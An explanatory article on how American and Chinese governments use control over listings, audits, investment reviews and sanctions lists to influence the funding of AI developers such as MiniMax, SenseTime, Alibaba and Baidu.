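# Capital market access as a state lever over AI companies across borders

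## How AI companies raise money across borders and where governments can step in

Capital market access is a company's ability to raise money from investors, either privately or by selling shares on a stock exchange. Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, depend on it more than most young companies because they spend heavily on research and computing for years before earning much revenue. Much of that money crosses borders. Chinese developers have taken dollars from foreign venture funds and sold shares in Hong Kong, and Chinese technology companies have listed in New York since at least 2000.

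Governments can interrupt cross-border funding of AI companies by refusing a listing, examining a company's data before it lists, demanding to see its auditor's files, barring their own investors from buying in, or reversing a completed sale. The United States and China both have such powers, and in December 2026 both were tightening them. It is debatable whether these powers give either state real influence over frontier AI development. Much depends on where the company is based, who holds its shares, and who else would fund it.

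### From the first shares to the stock market

A few engineers in Shanghai who want to train language models may well register a company in the Cayman Islands as one of their first legal steps. That company exists only to control the Chinese business and issue shares that foreigners can buy. Bankers use the term "red-chip" for a company like this, which is registered abroad but has its business and assets in mainland China. Founders like this structure because Hong Kong and New York offer looser rules and more foreign money, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing to bar young 'red-chip' firms from listing outside mainland China* (2026), a Reuters report. MiniMax, a Shanghai developer that planned to list in Hong Kong on 9 January 2026, is one such Cayman company.

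Chinese law restricts foreign ownership in some industries, including telecommunications, so owning the Chinese business through shares is not always possible. The restrictions affect AI developers because some public apps and websites need a licence for internet information services, a business in which foreigners can generally own no more than half. SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, told investors in its 2021 prospectus that foreign-ownership limits also applied to the licence for its Shanghai data centre.

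The usual way around China's limits on foreign ownership is the variable interest entity, or VIE, which gives foreign shareholders an interest in a Chinese operating company through contracts instead of shares. The founders, as Chinese citizens, own the operating company, which holds the licence. The foreign shareholders own a Cayman company, which sets up a subsidiary in China. That subsidiary signs contracts with the operating company and its owners: powers of attorney that hand over the owners' votes, a pledge of their shares, and an exclusive service agreement that pays out the profits as fees. The Cayman company then includes the operating company's results in its own accounts as if it owned the business. *Disclosure Considerations for China-Based Issuers*, guidance from staff at the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes the contracts as "intended to mimic direct ownership".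 The web company Sina was the first prominent Chinese user, for its Nasdaq listing in 2000, so the arrangement is also called the "Sina-model" (Financier Worldwide, *VIE structure*).

The Chinese government has never approved the VIE structure and could declare the contracts illegal at any time. SEC staff explain this risk to American investors in *U.S.-Listed Companies Operating Chinese Businesses Through a VIE Structure*. Chinese law will likely govern disputes over the contracts, and many agreements send them to a Chinese arbitration body. Beijing changed its position suddenly in July 2021, when it banned for-profit tutoring and also prohibited foreign investment in education companies through VIEs. The Chinese state therefore has leverage over a VIE company from the day its founders sign the contracts, years before any stock exchange is involved. MiniMax started out with such contracts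 and ended them in June 2025. It transferred two domain names to companies that its founder controls, which now hold the licences, and took direct ownership of the rest.

The developer then holds venture rounds, selling new shares to funds, usually at a higher price each time. Many of these are dollar funds, which raise US dollars, mostly from foreign institutions, and invest them in companies abroad. IDG Capital, which backed MiniMax, invested through funds whose money came mainly from overseas companies, pension funds and other funds. MiniMax raised about $1.56 billion in seven rounds between December 2021 and August 2025, and its valuation rose from $200 million to $4.24 billion.

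The American government can restrict investors through its outbound investment rule, a Treasury regulation in force since January 2025. The rule bans certain US investments in Chinese chip, quantum and AI companies and requires investors to report others. Congress put the programme into statute and widened it in December 2025. The programme also affects investments it does not ban. In Morgan Lewis' *The Manus Decision* (2026), lawyers in Shanghai describe how the institutions that supply venture funds worry about exposure to China, fund managers pass that concern on, and companies of Chinese origin have to restructure abroad to raise money. The Chinese government can also act on the developer, through a security review of foreign investment run by the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planner, and the commerce ministry. The review does not require a change of control,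 and an investor who gains "material influence" over a company's staff, finances, technology or operations may be enough to trigger it.

Some early shareholders want to cash out before any listing, so they sell their shares to new investors. The developer receives nothing from such a sale, but it still benefits because people invest more readily when they expect to be able to sell later. The American rule applies to equity investments broadly, so an American who buys shares directly from an early backer must make the same checks as one who buys new shares.

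An initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public on an exchange, gives governments more parties to regulate. The SEC oversees companies that list in New York, but it regulates their disclosures and does not judge whether the shares are worth buying. The United States has more power over these companies through their auditors. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects the auditors of companies listed in the United States, and the 2020 Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act bars trading in companies whose auditors the board cannot inspect. Beijing regulates the company itself, so a company cannot avoid its rules by switching exchanges. Before March 2023, a Chinese company with an overseas parent needed no approval to raise money abroad. Now it needs clearance from the China Securities Regulatory Commission, which has begun to refuse younger red-chip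 companies, and it may also have to pass a cybersecurity review.

An IPO can raise less than the private rounds before it. MiniMax expected to net about HK$3.8 billion ($490 million) from its Hong Kong IPO (Liao, 2025, *Chinese AI Developer MiniMax Launches Hong Kong IPO, Targets Jan. 9 Debut*). That is a little under a third of what it had already raised privately. In such cases, a government that controls only the exchange cannot act directly until the company has raised most of its money. It still has some influence over the earlier rounds, because investors who doubt they will be able to sell their shares should pay less for them.

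The founders might instead sell the whole company, which lets governments act against the buyer as well. In April 2026 the NDRC blocked the sale of Manus, a Chinese-founded maker of AI agents, to a large US technology company. Before agreeing to the deal, which valued it at about $2 billion, Manus had dissolved its Chinese entity and moved its core team to Singapore. The NDRC based its decision on where the engineers had developed the technology and ordered the parties to reverse the deal.

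Stage by stage, the main instruments are these:

| Stage | Whom a government can reach | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founding | Founders, operating company | No instrument specific to this stage | Limits on foreign ownership; power to reject VIE contracts |
| Venture rounds and sales of existing shares | Investor, company | Outbound investment rule (Treasury); for stakes in US companies, review by the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) | Security review of foreign investment (NDRC and commerce ministry) |
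| IPO and later trading | Company, exchange, auditor, investor | Disclosure rules (SEC); audit inspections, with a trading ban behind them; Treasury list that bars Americans from buying the shares of named companies; Pentagon and Commerce Department lists that put investors off | Listing clearance (securities regulator); cybersecurity review (Cyberspace Administration) |
| Sale of the company | Buyer, founders | CFIUS review of foreign buyers of US companies | Security review, with power to undo a closed deal |

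CFIUS appears in the American column because the map also covers US developers with foreign shareholders. These companies go through the same stages, but here the US government is protecting them from foreign investment.

### Three aims behind the same instruments

People who disagree about whether these instruments work often have different purposes in mind. One purpose, which the American outbound rule serves, is to deny a rival money and the know-how that experienced investors bring. *How to Fight an Economic War* (Fishman 2026), a guide to economic pressure by a scholar at the Council on Foreign Relations, describes US export controls on chips in similar terms, as a strategy of attrition that targets China's capabilities rather than its behaviour. Success is hard to achieve by this standard, because a rival that replaces all the lost money from other sources has been denied at most the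 investors' know-how.

Governments also intervene to keep a company and its technology at home. The Manus order is the clearest example. Morgan Lewis's lawyers think it reflects a concern that companies could restructure to move the results of publicly supported research abroad. A government with this aim can accept foreign investment, even if it makes the developer richer, as long as the engineers and intellectual property stay in the country.

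Governments also want information. Audit inspections let American officials review the work Chinese accountants do on Chinese companies, and the Treasury learns who is investing in what from the notices investors file under the outbound rule.

These purposes conflict. Denial cuts the market connection that information depends on. A company that leaves the New York market eventually stops filing accounts there, so a delisting threat produces information only until it is carried out. American denial has also helped to provoke Chinese retention, because companies that moved abroad to qualify for US capital were doing what Beijing's security review exists to prevent.

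Fishman distinguishes denial from coercion, which uses pressure to change what another government does. A state should use its leverage now if it wants to deny, but if it wants to coerce, it should hold that leverage in reserve while the other side grows dependent. Officials who have not chosen between the two goals may well pursue both halfway and achieve neither.

### Weaponized interdependence

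*Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) gives the standard account of how economic ties turn into leverage. *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) defines the term as a condition in which an actor exploits its position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage over others.

Farrell and Newman argue that as a network of banks or other institutions grows, newcomers tend to connect to the members that already have the most ties, because those members link them to everybody else. Eventually a few hubs carry most of the traffic. Their main financial example is SWIFT, the cooperative near Brussels through which banks send one another payment instructions. About 500 firms in 22 countries used it in 1977, and by 2016 it served some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries. Its founders wanted a faster and safer replacement for telex, but governments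 could also use the system they built to watch much of the world's banking or shut somebody out of it.

A state can use a hub to watch others or to shut them out. Farrell and Newman call the first the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which a few people can observe everyone else, and the second the chokepoint effect. To do either, the state needs authority over the hub as well as laws and agencies that let it give the hub orders. The United States could gather intelligence from the internet companies on its soil, but it had no domestic institutions for ordering them to cut others off. The European Union had SWIFT on its territory but no equivalent of the US Treasury's sanctions office, so it could exercise control only when its members agreed unanimously.

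Farrell and Newman argue that finance and the internet have become concentrated around a few hubs. This contradicts the earlier view of Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, whose work founded the study of interdependence, that networks have several possible hubs and that lopsided ones even out over time. Farrell and Newman grant that some markets have no hub to seize. Oil, for example, has many sellers and trades freely.

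Capital for AI is partly concentrated in hubs, like SWIFT, and partly interchangeable, like oil. A stock exchange behaves like a hub because buyers go where the sellers are, and it has one regulator. Venture money is closer to oil, since a dollar from one fund buys the same computing time as a dollar from another. This suggests that governments should have more leverage over IPOs than over private rounds, which is a problem for a government trying to cut companies off from capital if private rounds supply most of the money. The Manus order fits this model poorly. Beijing's power there came from the origin of the technology and from whatever ties the parties still had to China, so it was more a matter of territorial authority than of control over a hub.

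### What makes the lever strong

Three conditions follow for a government that wants to move a developer by way of its funding.

To step in, a government must have jurisdiction over someone the money has to pass through, and an agency able to use it. The strength of that jurisdiction varies. Lawyers at Morgan Lewis think the force of a Chinese order against a company that has left China depends on what remains there: the founders' families, the buyer's sales and suppliers, and the company's staff and data. A buyer with no Chinese business and founders with no relatives in China could more easily ignore the order.

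Denying access gives a government leverage only when there are few substitutes. Fishman sets a high standard of near monopoly with no short-term replacement. Nearly 90 percent of foreign exchange transactions involve the dollar, so losing access to dollars does serious harm. The United States takes only about 13 percent of the world's imports, so a country that loses the American market can still sell to nearly everyone else. For a Chinese developer, losing access to New York's exchanges looks more like losing the American import market, because Hong Kong is an alternative. Companies raised HK$404 billion through IPOs there in the first ten months of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne.

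For this leverage to work, the developer must also need the money soon. MiniMax had spent only about 30 percent of its private funding when it was preparing to list, so it could have waited for some time if it had been refused. A laboratory inside a profitable internet company may not need outside shareholders. Independent developers with large computing bills and little cash are the most exposed.

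Fishman adds the test that a government should lose much less than its target. Hong Kong loses listings when China refuses to approve them, and American funds lose whatever the investments banned by the US would have earned. Both governments can probably bear these losses, but the people who take them lobby for exemptions.

Even a lever that meets every condition weakens with use. After US sanctions hit Russia in 2014, China built its own system for clearing payments in renminbi, which now has roughly 1,700 participating institutions. In a later essay, *The Weaponized World Economy*, Farrell argues that other powers can now use their own chokepoints against the United States. In AI funding, adapting can be as simple as changing where a company is incorporated. StepFun, a Chinese developer that wants to list overseas, has been moving its legal home back to China to get Beijing's permission,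 according to Reuters' sources. The move puts the parent company, as well as the business beneath it, under Chinese law.

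## American audit inspections and the threat of delisting

The Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act (HFCAA), which became law on 18 December 2020, backs American audit inspections with the threat of a trading ban. It is the strongest threat the United States holds over Chinese companies that trade in New York. It applies to Alibaba and Baidu, two of China's largest AI developers, on the same terms as to companies outside the technology industry. The law worked at least once, in 2022, when Chinese regulators agreed to full inspections after refusing them for more than a decade.

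### Why auditors' files became a diplomatic matter

An auditor checks a company's accounts by collecting evidence, such as letters from banks that confirm balances, samples of contracts and notes on how managers arrived at an estimate. Accountants call these records working papers. Inspectors from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002 after the Enron and WorldCom frauds, pick some of an audit firm's clients, read the working papers and question the staff. They decide whether the firm did enough work to justify its audit opinion, but they do not repeat the audit. If a cloud company books a large sale to a business that its founder also owns, an inspector will want to see how the auditor checked that the sale was real.

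Chinese officials refused these inspections for years, saying that working papers could contain state secrets, which is plausible for an oil company or a telephone network. ChinaFile's podcast *China Versus the SEC* (2012) dates from the month when the SEC began proceedings against the Chinese affiliates of five large accounting networks for refusing to hand over papers on clients suspected of fraud. The firms replied that Chinese law forbade it. In 2014 an SEC judge ordered a six-month suspension for four of them, but they appealed and settled a year later for $500,000 each.

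China later wrote its refusal into law. Since March 2020, Article 177 of its securities law has barred foreign regulators from directly investigating or collecting evidence in China, and barred anyone from giving foreigners documents about securities business without official consent. Audit firms in China therefore cannot legally send their files to American regulators without that consent, even if the client agrees.

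By 2021 the disagreement had narrowed to who would read the audit papers first. Chinese authorities insisted on reviewing them before the PCAOB did, and on giving access only under a cooperation agreement, as Flook reported in *PCAOB Issues Report on China, Hong Kong Determinations* (2021). The agreement was not a major obstacle, since the PCAOB had signed one with more than 20 other foreign authorities. The prior review was harder to accept because officials could remove material from a file without the inspector knowing what they had taken out.

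### From a finding to a trading ban

Under the HFCAA, the PCAOB considers at least once a year whether a foreign government's position stops it from inspecting or investigating audit firms "completely". If so, the SEC acts on the companies those firms audit. The PCAOB looks at whether it can choose which audits to examine, get the documents and people it needs in time, and otherwise work as American law requires. Its finding covers audit firms in a particular place and names no listed company. The board made such a finding for mainland China and Hong Kong in December 2021. By its count, 15 firms there had signed audit reports for 191 public companies, with a combined value of about $1.9 trillion, in the 13 months to September 2021.

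As annual reports come in, the SEC puts each company that used one of the named auditors on a provisional list. The company then has 15 business days to show that the SEC has made a mistake, according to the law firm Davis Polk, after which the identification is final. An identified company must file documents to show that no foreign government owns or controls it. A foreign company must also disclose, among other things, how much of it governments own and which of its directors are Communist Party officials. The SEC's final rules, which its chair Gensler (2021) announced, clarified how these duties apply to VIEs, so a Cayman parent must also meet them for its Chinese operating company.

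Congress first required three consecutive years of identification before a trading ban, then cut this to two in December 2022. After the second year, the SEC must prohibit trading on every American exchange and over the counter, where brokers deal directly with one another. This is harsher than an ordinary delisting, after which shares often keep trading over the counter. According to the SEC's *Trading Prohibitions on Foreign Companies Under the HFCAA*, the ban ends only when the company has filed accounts from an auditor that the PCAOB can inspect, has certified that it retained that auditor, and has obtained an SEC order. If the company is identified again, it faces a ban of at least five years.

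Baidu's case shows how the count works. Its financial year ends in December, and its auditor is the mainland Chinese affiliate of Ernst & Young. Baidu filed its 2021 accounts in March 2022, the SEC put it on the provisional list within days, and the period for objections ended in April. This counted as the first year. If nothing had changed, the 2022 accounts would have led to a second identification in spring 2023, and the 2023 accounts to a third in spring 2024. Trading would have stopped in 2024 under the original count and in 2023 under the shorter one. Neither happened, because the PCAOB withdrew its finding in December 2022. The law firm Winston & Strawn told clients that this reset the count.

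A new PCAOB finding would restart the two-year count toward a trading ban. If it came in January 2027, Baidu's 2026 accounts, filed that spring, would count as year one and its 2027 accounts as year two, so the ban would take effect around spring 2028. That would leave more than a year for Beijing to give way or for shareholders to move their holdings to Hong Kong, where Baidu also trades.

A company could also look for an auditor outside China, as several did in 2022. But someone still has to audit the Chinese business on site, and the December 2022 amendment lets the PCAOB base a finding on the position of any foreign authority. Chinese obstruction of an audit firm in Singapore could now lead to a finding.

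### The 2022 agreement and the companies that left

The SEC named its first companies in March 2022, and within months more than 160 were on its provisional or final lists, according to the legal publisher JD Supra. Baidu was among the early ones, and Alibaba was added in July. The PCAOB had opened three investigations of Chinese and Hong Kong firms in March, and in April the China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC) began helping it obtain documents, a shift in China's position.

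On 26 August 2022 the PCAOB signed an agreement with the CSRC and China's finance ministry. It allowed PCAOB inspectors to choose firms and audits without consulting Chinese officials, see complete working papers and keep what they needed, and interview anyone involved. The CSRC, however, told the Chinese public that the Americans would receive papers through Chinese regulators, who would also take part in interviews. The PCAOB's chair, Erica Williams, said the real test would be whether inspectors got access in practice.

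The test lasted nine weeks, from September to November. More than 30 PCAOB staff, over twice the normal team size, worked in Hong Kong and examined eight audits by KPMG's mainland firm and PricewaterhouseCoopers in Hong Kong. According to the PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* (2022) on the inspections, the inspectors deliberately included kinds of audit that China had previously refused to open to them, such as those of large state-owned enterprises. They chose five audits at first and later added three, one in response to a firm's disclosure on the first day of field work. The Chinese authorities met the deadlines for both document transfers the inspectors requested. On 15 December the board voted that it had full access and withdrew the 2021 finding.

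With full access, inspectors found serious deficiencies in all four of the KPMG audits they examined and in three of the four by PricewaterhouseCoopers, according to the inspection reports of May 2023. Williams had warned in the PCAOB (2022) statement that nobody should read the vote as a "clean bill of health". People familiar with the next round told the Taipei Times (2023) that other Chinese firms then studied the reports to learn what inspectors would look for.

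Williams said that only the leverage of the HFCAA had made this possible. The dates support her, though she had an interest in saying so. More than ten years of talks had produced no lasting access, and Chinese regulators began to help within weeks of the first identifications. Beijing also had other reasons to cooperate. Chinese technology shares had crashed early in 2022, and in March the vice-premier, Liu He, had publicly promised support for overseas listings and progress with the American regulators. The law probably worked because it required something Beijing could grant without much harm to itself. It was meant to coerce a narrow change in behaviour, not to deny companies access to capital.

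The audit files that Beijing cared about most could also be protected if state-owned companies left New York, since a company that has delisted there and ended its registration with the SEC no longer produces audits for the PCAOB to inspect. On 12 August 2022, two weeks before the agreement, five state-owned companies announced plans to leave the New York Stock Exchange: PetroChina, Sinopec, Sinopec's Shanghai petrochemical subsidiary, the aluminium producer Chalco and China Life Insurance. They cited the small volume of their shares traded there and the cost of American filings. Two state airlines, China Eastern and China Southern, followed in January 2023, a month after the finding of full access had removed the legal danger. Cost may be the whole explanation, but it would be odd for all seven to decide to leave for that reason within six months.

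China adjusted its own law for the companies that stayed. In February 2023 the CSRC, the finance ministry and the agencies for state secrets and archives issued new rules on confidentiality and archives for companies listing abroad, which took effect on 31 March. The 2009 version had said that on-site inspections should be carried out mainly by Chinese regulators. The new rules dropped this and required foreign inspections to go through cross-border cooperation, which made the 2022 agreement workable under Chinese law. They apply to both red-chip companies and companies registered in China.

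The 2023 rules are otherwise strict. Working papers that accountants produce in mainland China must stay there unless officials approve a transfer. A company needs government approval before it gives a state secret to its auditor, and must follow a separate procedure for other material that could harm national security if it leaked. The PCAOB tests whether inspectors can see everything in the audit file, but inspectors with full access could still miss a sensitive contract that the company withheld from its accountants.

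### Renewed scrutiny in 2026

Inspection access has led to some penalties. In July 2025, on Williams's last day as chair, the PCAOB revoked the registration of Centurion ZD, a Hong Kong accounting firm, over its audits of the coffee chain Luckin and two other companies. The firm and its only partner jointly paid a $75,000 fine, according to Bloomberg Tax's *US Audit Board Chair Presses China Inspection Access on Last Day* (2025).

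Politicians in Washington have nonetheless grown more suspicious. A presidential memorandum of February 2025 on investment and national security ordered reviews of whether companies covered by the HFCAA met adequate auditing standards and of the VIE structures they use. A year later the SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, told the Senate Banking Committee that new PCAOB members would look into whether auditors had "robust access" in China. *US SEC's Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance* (Roland, 2026) reports that this came amid suspicion that China was gaming the agreement.

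In October 2026 the new PCAOB chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, spent four days in China. He observed inspections in Shanghai and on 14 October met the CSRC's chairman, Wu Qing, and a vice-minister of finance, Guo Tingting, in Beijing. China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026) presents the trip as an effort to sustain the 2022 agreement while Washington steps up its scrutiny. Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026) reports that it was the first visit to the mainland by a head of the PCAOB since the agreement took effect, and that the American side repeated that it would not lower its standards in China.

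So far the suspicion has had no legal effect. The PCAOB's *All Oversight Updates* (2026), a log of its announcements, shows no new finding against China between June and 10 November. Without one, the SEC cannot identify any company, and no company's count toward delisting can start.

The quality of the inspections is a separate worry. The SEC cut the PCAOB's budget for 2026 by about 9 percent. In August the board published reports showing startling improvement at the largest American audit firms, and *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) raises the question of whether that improvement is real. If inspectors have become more lenient, China could remain in full compliance while Americans learn less and less from the inspections.

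### Other conditions for a New York listing

A Chinese company with an acceptable auditor still has to satisfy the SEC on disclosure. In July 2021 SEC Chair Gary Gensler told his staff to hold back new share offerings by Chinese companies until the prospectuses were clearer about variable interest entities (VIEs). Companies had to disclose the shell structure, how money moved through it, whether Beijing had approved or refused the listing, and the risk that the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act could end trading in their shares. The staff later put these demands, which do not prohibit VIEs, into a sample letter to Chinese issuers.

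Nasdaq's new minimum, by contrast, does keep companies out. The SEC approved it on 14 May 2026, and it took effect a month later. A China-based company must now raise at least $25 million from the public in its IPO, through underwriters who commit to buy the whole issue. A company that merges with a listed one or moves up from another market needs at least $25 million in freely tradable public shares. Dunshee (2026), a lawyer at Cooley, notes that a late change limited direct listings, in which a company sells no new shares, to Nasdaq's top tier. Chinese companies that list this way may need public shares worth $250 million.

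The stated reason for Nasdaq's $25 million minimum for IPOs by China-based companies was fraud. Chinese companies made up less than a tenth of Nasdaq's listings but about 70 percent of the market-manipulation cases it referred to regulators between August 2022 and April 2025 (Greenberg Traurig, *SEC Approves Nasdaq's $25 Million IPO Requirement for China-Based Companies*, 2026). Very small offerings are easier to manipulate because a few people can hold most of the shares. The rule is hardly aimed at AI developers. MiniMax expected to raise about $490 million in Hong Kong, almost 20 times the minimum.

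Nasdaq's definition of "China-based" may matter more to them than the sum. The exchange considers where a company's records, assets, revenue, managers and staff are, not only where it is registered or has its headquarters. It also counts directors and officers who are Chinese citizens, wherever they live. Nasdaq weighs these factors together, and no single one is decisive. A start-up that moves to Singapore might therefore still fall under the rule if most of its engineers remain in China, or if most of its directors and officers are Chinese citizens.

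The change that could affect the most companies, a narrower definition of "foreign private issuer", is still pending. The SEC exempts these issuers from quarterly reports and some other duties, on the theory that a regulator at home already supervises them. A foreign company loses this status only if Americans hold more than half of its voting shares and it has strong business ties to the United States. In 2003 most such companies came from Canada and Britain. By 2023 the most common place of registration was the Cayman Islands and the most common headquarters was mainland China. In June 2025 the SEC asked for comments on narrowing the definition, and its officials said that many Chinese firms benefited unduly from the current one, according to the South China Morning Post's *Wall Street's top regulator singles out China*.

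The options for deciding which foreign companies keep lighter reporting rules include requiring a real trading volume abroad, a listing on a "major foreign exchange", or a home regulator that the SEC considers strong. By mid-2026 the SEC had not chosen, but it had left foreign companies out of a package of looser rules until it finished its review. Pinsent Masons' *SEC proposals suggest forthcoming changes for the foreign private issuer regime* takes this as a sign that changes are coming. Alibaba and Baidu also trade in Hong Kong and would probably pass the first two tests. A company that trades only in New York could fail them and would then have to report like an American one. Congress has already removed one exemption, and since March 2026 the directors and officers of foreign issuers have had to report their own dealings in the company's shares.

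The definition of a foreign private issuer also affects share sales outside the United States. Companies that sell shares abroad without registering them with the SEC rely on an exemption called Regulation S, which has lighter conditions for foreign private issuers. Pinsent Masons' lawyers warn that a company that lost this status could also find offshore sales harder. A change to the American definition might therefore affect a Chinese AI developer listed only in Hong Kong, even if it had never filed anything with the SEC.

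### Which AI companies the rules touch

The HFCAA applies only to companies that file annual reports with the SEC. Among large Chinese AI developers, that means Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, and Baidu, which makes Ernie. It also covers a few suppliers of data centres and cloud computing that are listed on Nasdaq, such as GDS and Kingsoft Cloud. It does not cover Tencent, whose shares trade over the counter in the United States without such filings, or most independent model developers. SenseTime and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong, and DeepSeek was funded by its founder's hedge fund.

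The threat of delisting comes late for the two companies it does reach. Alibaba raised $25 billion in New York in 2014 and would keep that money even if it were delisted, since a trading ban only stops investors from selling shares to one another. It would lose a place to sell new shares, and the shares it gives to staff would be worth less if the price fell. In February 2025 Alibaba promised to spend 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on cloud computing and AI over three years. Much of the cash for that comes from its shopping business, and when it wanted more, in September 2025, it sold $3.2 billion of convertible bonds. Delisting would be costly for Alibaba but probably would not lead it to cancel a training run.

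### Investor protection as technology policy

American officials sometimes treat Chinese companies' listings as a bargaining chip. When a television interviewer asked Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in April 2025 about removing Chinese companies from American exchanges, he said everything was on the table. The HFCAA is poorly suited to this because it depends on a finding about access to audits, which the Chinese government can prevent by letting inspectors in. Alibaba could then stay listed in New York whatever AI models it trained. If the PCAOB made the finding for other reasons while its inspectors were working freely in Shanghai, the finding could be challenged in court.

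Using the law that way would also undo what it has achieved. Beijing opened the audit files in return for an end to the delisting threat, and it would have no reason to keep them open if the United States delisted Chinese companies anyway.

The American government might still learn something about Chinese AI from the inspections. Alibaba's accounts show how much it spends on equipment, and an auditor's file could well contain its contracts with suppliers. But the law that created the PCAOB keeps inspection material confidential and lets the board share it only with the SEC, prosecutors and certain other regulators. These do not include the Commerce Department, which enforces the limits on selling advanced chips to China, though its officials can read what Alibaba publishes.

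Lawmakers who want Chinese technology companies out of American markets, regardless of what their auditors show, have therefore begun to look for other powers. In July 2026 Senator Rick Scott and Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, gave the SEC 60 days to act against stocks with links to the Chinese military. One power at issue lets the SEC suspend trading in a stock for up to ten days. The law blog Securities Lawyer 101 (2026) argues that even this can do permanent damage, because brokers may refuse to handle the shares afterwards, although a large company with an active listing abroad would probably survive. This power, too, exists to protect investors, but the case for using it here depends much more on who the company works for than on the quality of its accounts.

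## American lists that cut named companies off from investors

The US government publishes three lists that name Chinese companies for their ties to the Chinese state or for how their technology is used. Only the Treasury's list bars Americans from investing in the companies it names, though news reports tend to call all three blacklists.

| List | Department | Effect on an American investor | Main other effect | Some AI companies on it |
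|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese Military-Industrial Complex Companies List | Treasury | Ban on buying the company's publicly traded securities | None on ordinary trade | SenseTime, Megvii, Yitu |
| 1260H list of Chinese military companies | Defense (the Pentagon) | No ban | Exclusion from Pentagon contracts | Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent |
| Entity List | Commerce | No ban | Licence needed to send the company US technology | SenseTime, Zhipu |

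### What each list does

President Trump created the investment ban by executive order in November 2020, and President Biden rewrote it in June 2021. Biden's order lets the Treasury name companies that work in China's defence or surveillance technology sectors, as well as companies that own them or belong to them. *Chinese Military Companies Sanctions*, a set of answers from OFAC, the Treasury office that runs the list, explains that the ban starts 60 days after the Treasury names a company and covers that company's securities on any exchange in the world, in any currency. Americans who already own the shares have 365 days from the date the company is named to sell them. After that they may keep the shares and collect dividends, but they need permission to sell.

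The ban has large gaps. It applies only to publicly traded securities, so it does not stop an American fund from joining a private venture round. An American may also manage a foreign fund that buys the banned shares, as long as no American benefits from the purchase. Sanctions usually extend to any company that is at least half owned by sanctioned ones, but this ban covers a subsidiary only if the Treasury lists it by name.

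Section 1260H of the 2021 defence act requires the Pentagon to publish a list every year through 2030 of "Chinese military companies" that operate directly or indirectly in the United States. The list began as a way to name and shame, according to WilmerHale's *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, and Congress has since attached penalties to it. The Pentagon has been barred from signing contracts with listed companies since 30 June 2026, and on 30 June 2027 the ban will extend to many goods and services they produce. Another law bars contractors from using a listed company's AI products in Pentagon work without a waiver, so an American firm that built a tool on Alibaba's Qwen models would have to keep it out of that work.

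None of this stops anyone from buying the named companies' shares. Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors for cars, raised about HK$4.2 billion in Hong Kong in September 2025 while it was on the list. But investors do react when a company is named. Tencent's shares fell about 7 percent when the Pentagon named it in January 2025, and a lawyer for Hesai told Todd (2026), in *Litigators of the Week*, that the label had hurt the company's share price and scared customers.

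The Entity List restricts exports, so it affects investors indirectly. A developer that cannot buy American chips freely is worth less, but the list does not bar Americans from owning it. The Commerce Department added Zhipu, a Beijing developer of language models, in January 2025, and Zhipu sold shares in Hong Kong a year later.

### SenseTime's IPO

The US government put SenseTime, a face-recognition company founded in Hong Kong in 2014, on two of these lists, one after the other. In October 2019 the Commerce Department added its main Beijing subsidiary to the Entity List over the surveillance of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. The company kept preparing an IPO open to American investors. By then it had raised most of its money, about $5.2 billion, privately.

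On 7 December 2021 SenseTime began selling 1.5 billion shares in Hong Kong to raise up to $767 million, with trading due to start on 17 December. On 10 December the Treasury added SenseTime to its list, saying the company had developed software that could identify Uyghurs by their faces. SenseTime called the accusation unfounded, postponed the IPO three days later and refunded those who had applied for shares.

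The ban would not take effect until 8 February 2022, weeks after the planned first day of trading. SenseTime also told investors that the Treasury had named a subsidiary, SenseTime Group Limited, while the company selling the shares was its Cayman parent, SenseTime Group Inc. Under OFAC's guidance, the ban covers only companies whose names exactly match those on the list. SenseTime still excluded American investors when it relaunched the offering on 20 December, because the rules might change. It was probably right to be careful, since the Treasury could have added the parent's name at any time, and American buyers would then have had a year to sell.

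The new offering had the same size and price range as the old one. Nine cornerstone investors, who promise before an IPO to buy a fixed amount and hold it for some months, took about $510 million of the shares, up from $450 million in the first attempt. State-backed Chinese funds led the group, including a national fund for reforming state-owned companies and an investment company owned by a Shanghai district. SenseTime priced the shares at the bottom of the range and raised about $740 million. The shares began trading on 30 December and closed 7 percent higher.

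The Treasury's action therefore delayed SenseTime's IPO by about two weeks and left the company at most $27 million short of the sum it had sought. Press reports earlier in 2021 had mentioned an IPO of up to $2 billion, but SenseTime had cut its plans before the Treasury acted. The American money was easy to replace because the offering was small and Chinese state funds wanted it to succeed.

SenseTime's shares lost almost half their value in one day in June 2022, when early investors became free to sell. The company moved into generative AI, which brought in more than 60 percent of its revenue in 2024, but it still lost 4.3 billion yuan that year. It kept raising money by selling new shares, at HK$1.20 in June 2024 and HK$1.50 that December, compared with HK$3.85 in the IPO. It might have got a better price if Americans had been able to buy, but it also had years of losses and shrinking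 sales of surveillance systems to Chinese cities, and there is no good way to separate the effects of these from the effect of the ban.

### Why index funds react

An index fund buys the shares in a published index in proportion to their weight, and its manager does not pick companies. Under OFAC's rules, the Treasury's ban on investing in a listed company also covers funds designed to give exposure to it, however small its share of the fund. An American could break the law by buying a fund with a fraction of a percent in one listed company.

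The index compilers MSCI, FTSE Russell and S&P Dow Jones all removed Chinese companies in the weeks after the first order. Funds that track their indexes then had to sell, including funds in Europe and Asia that American law does not bind. The New York Stock Exchange also delisted China's three big state telephone companies in January 2021, after reversing itself twice. It has never delisted a company in this way over audits.

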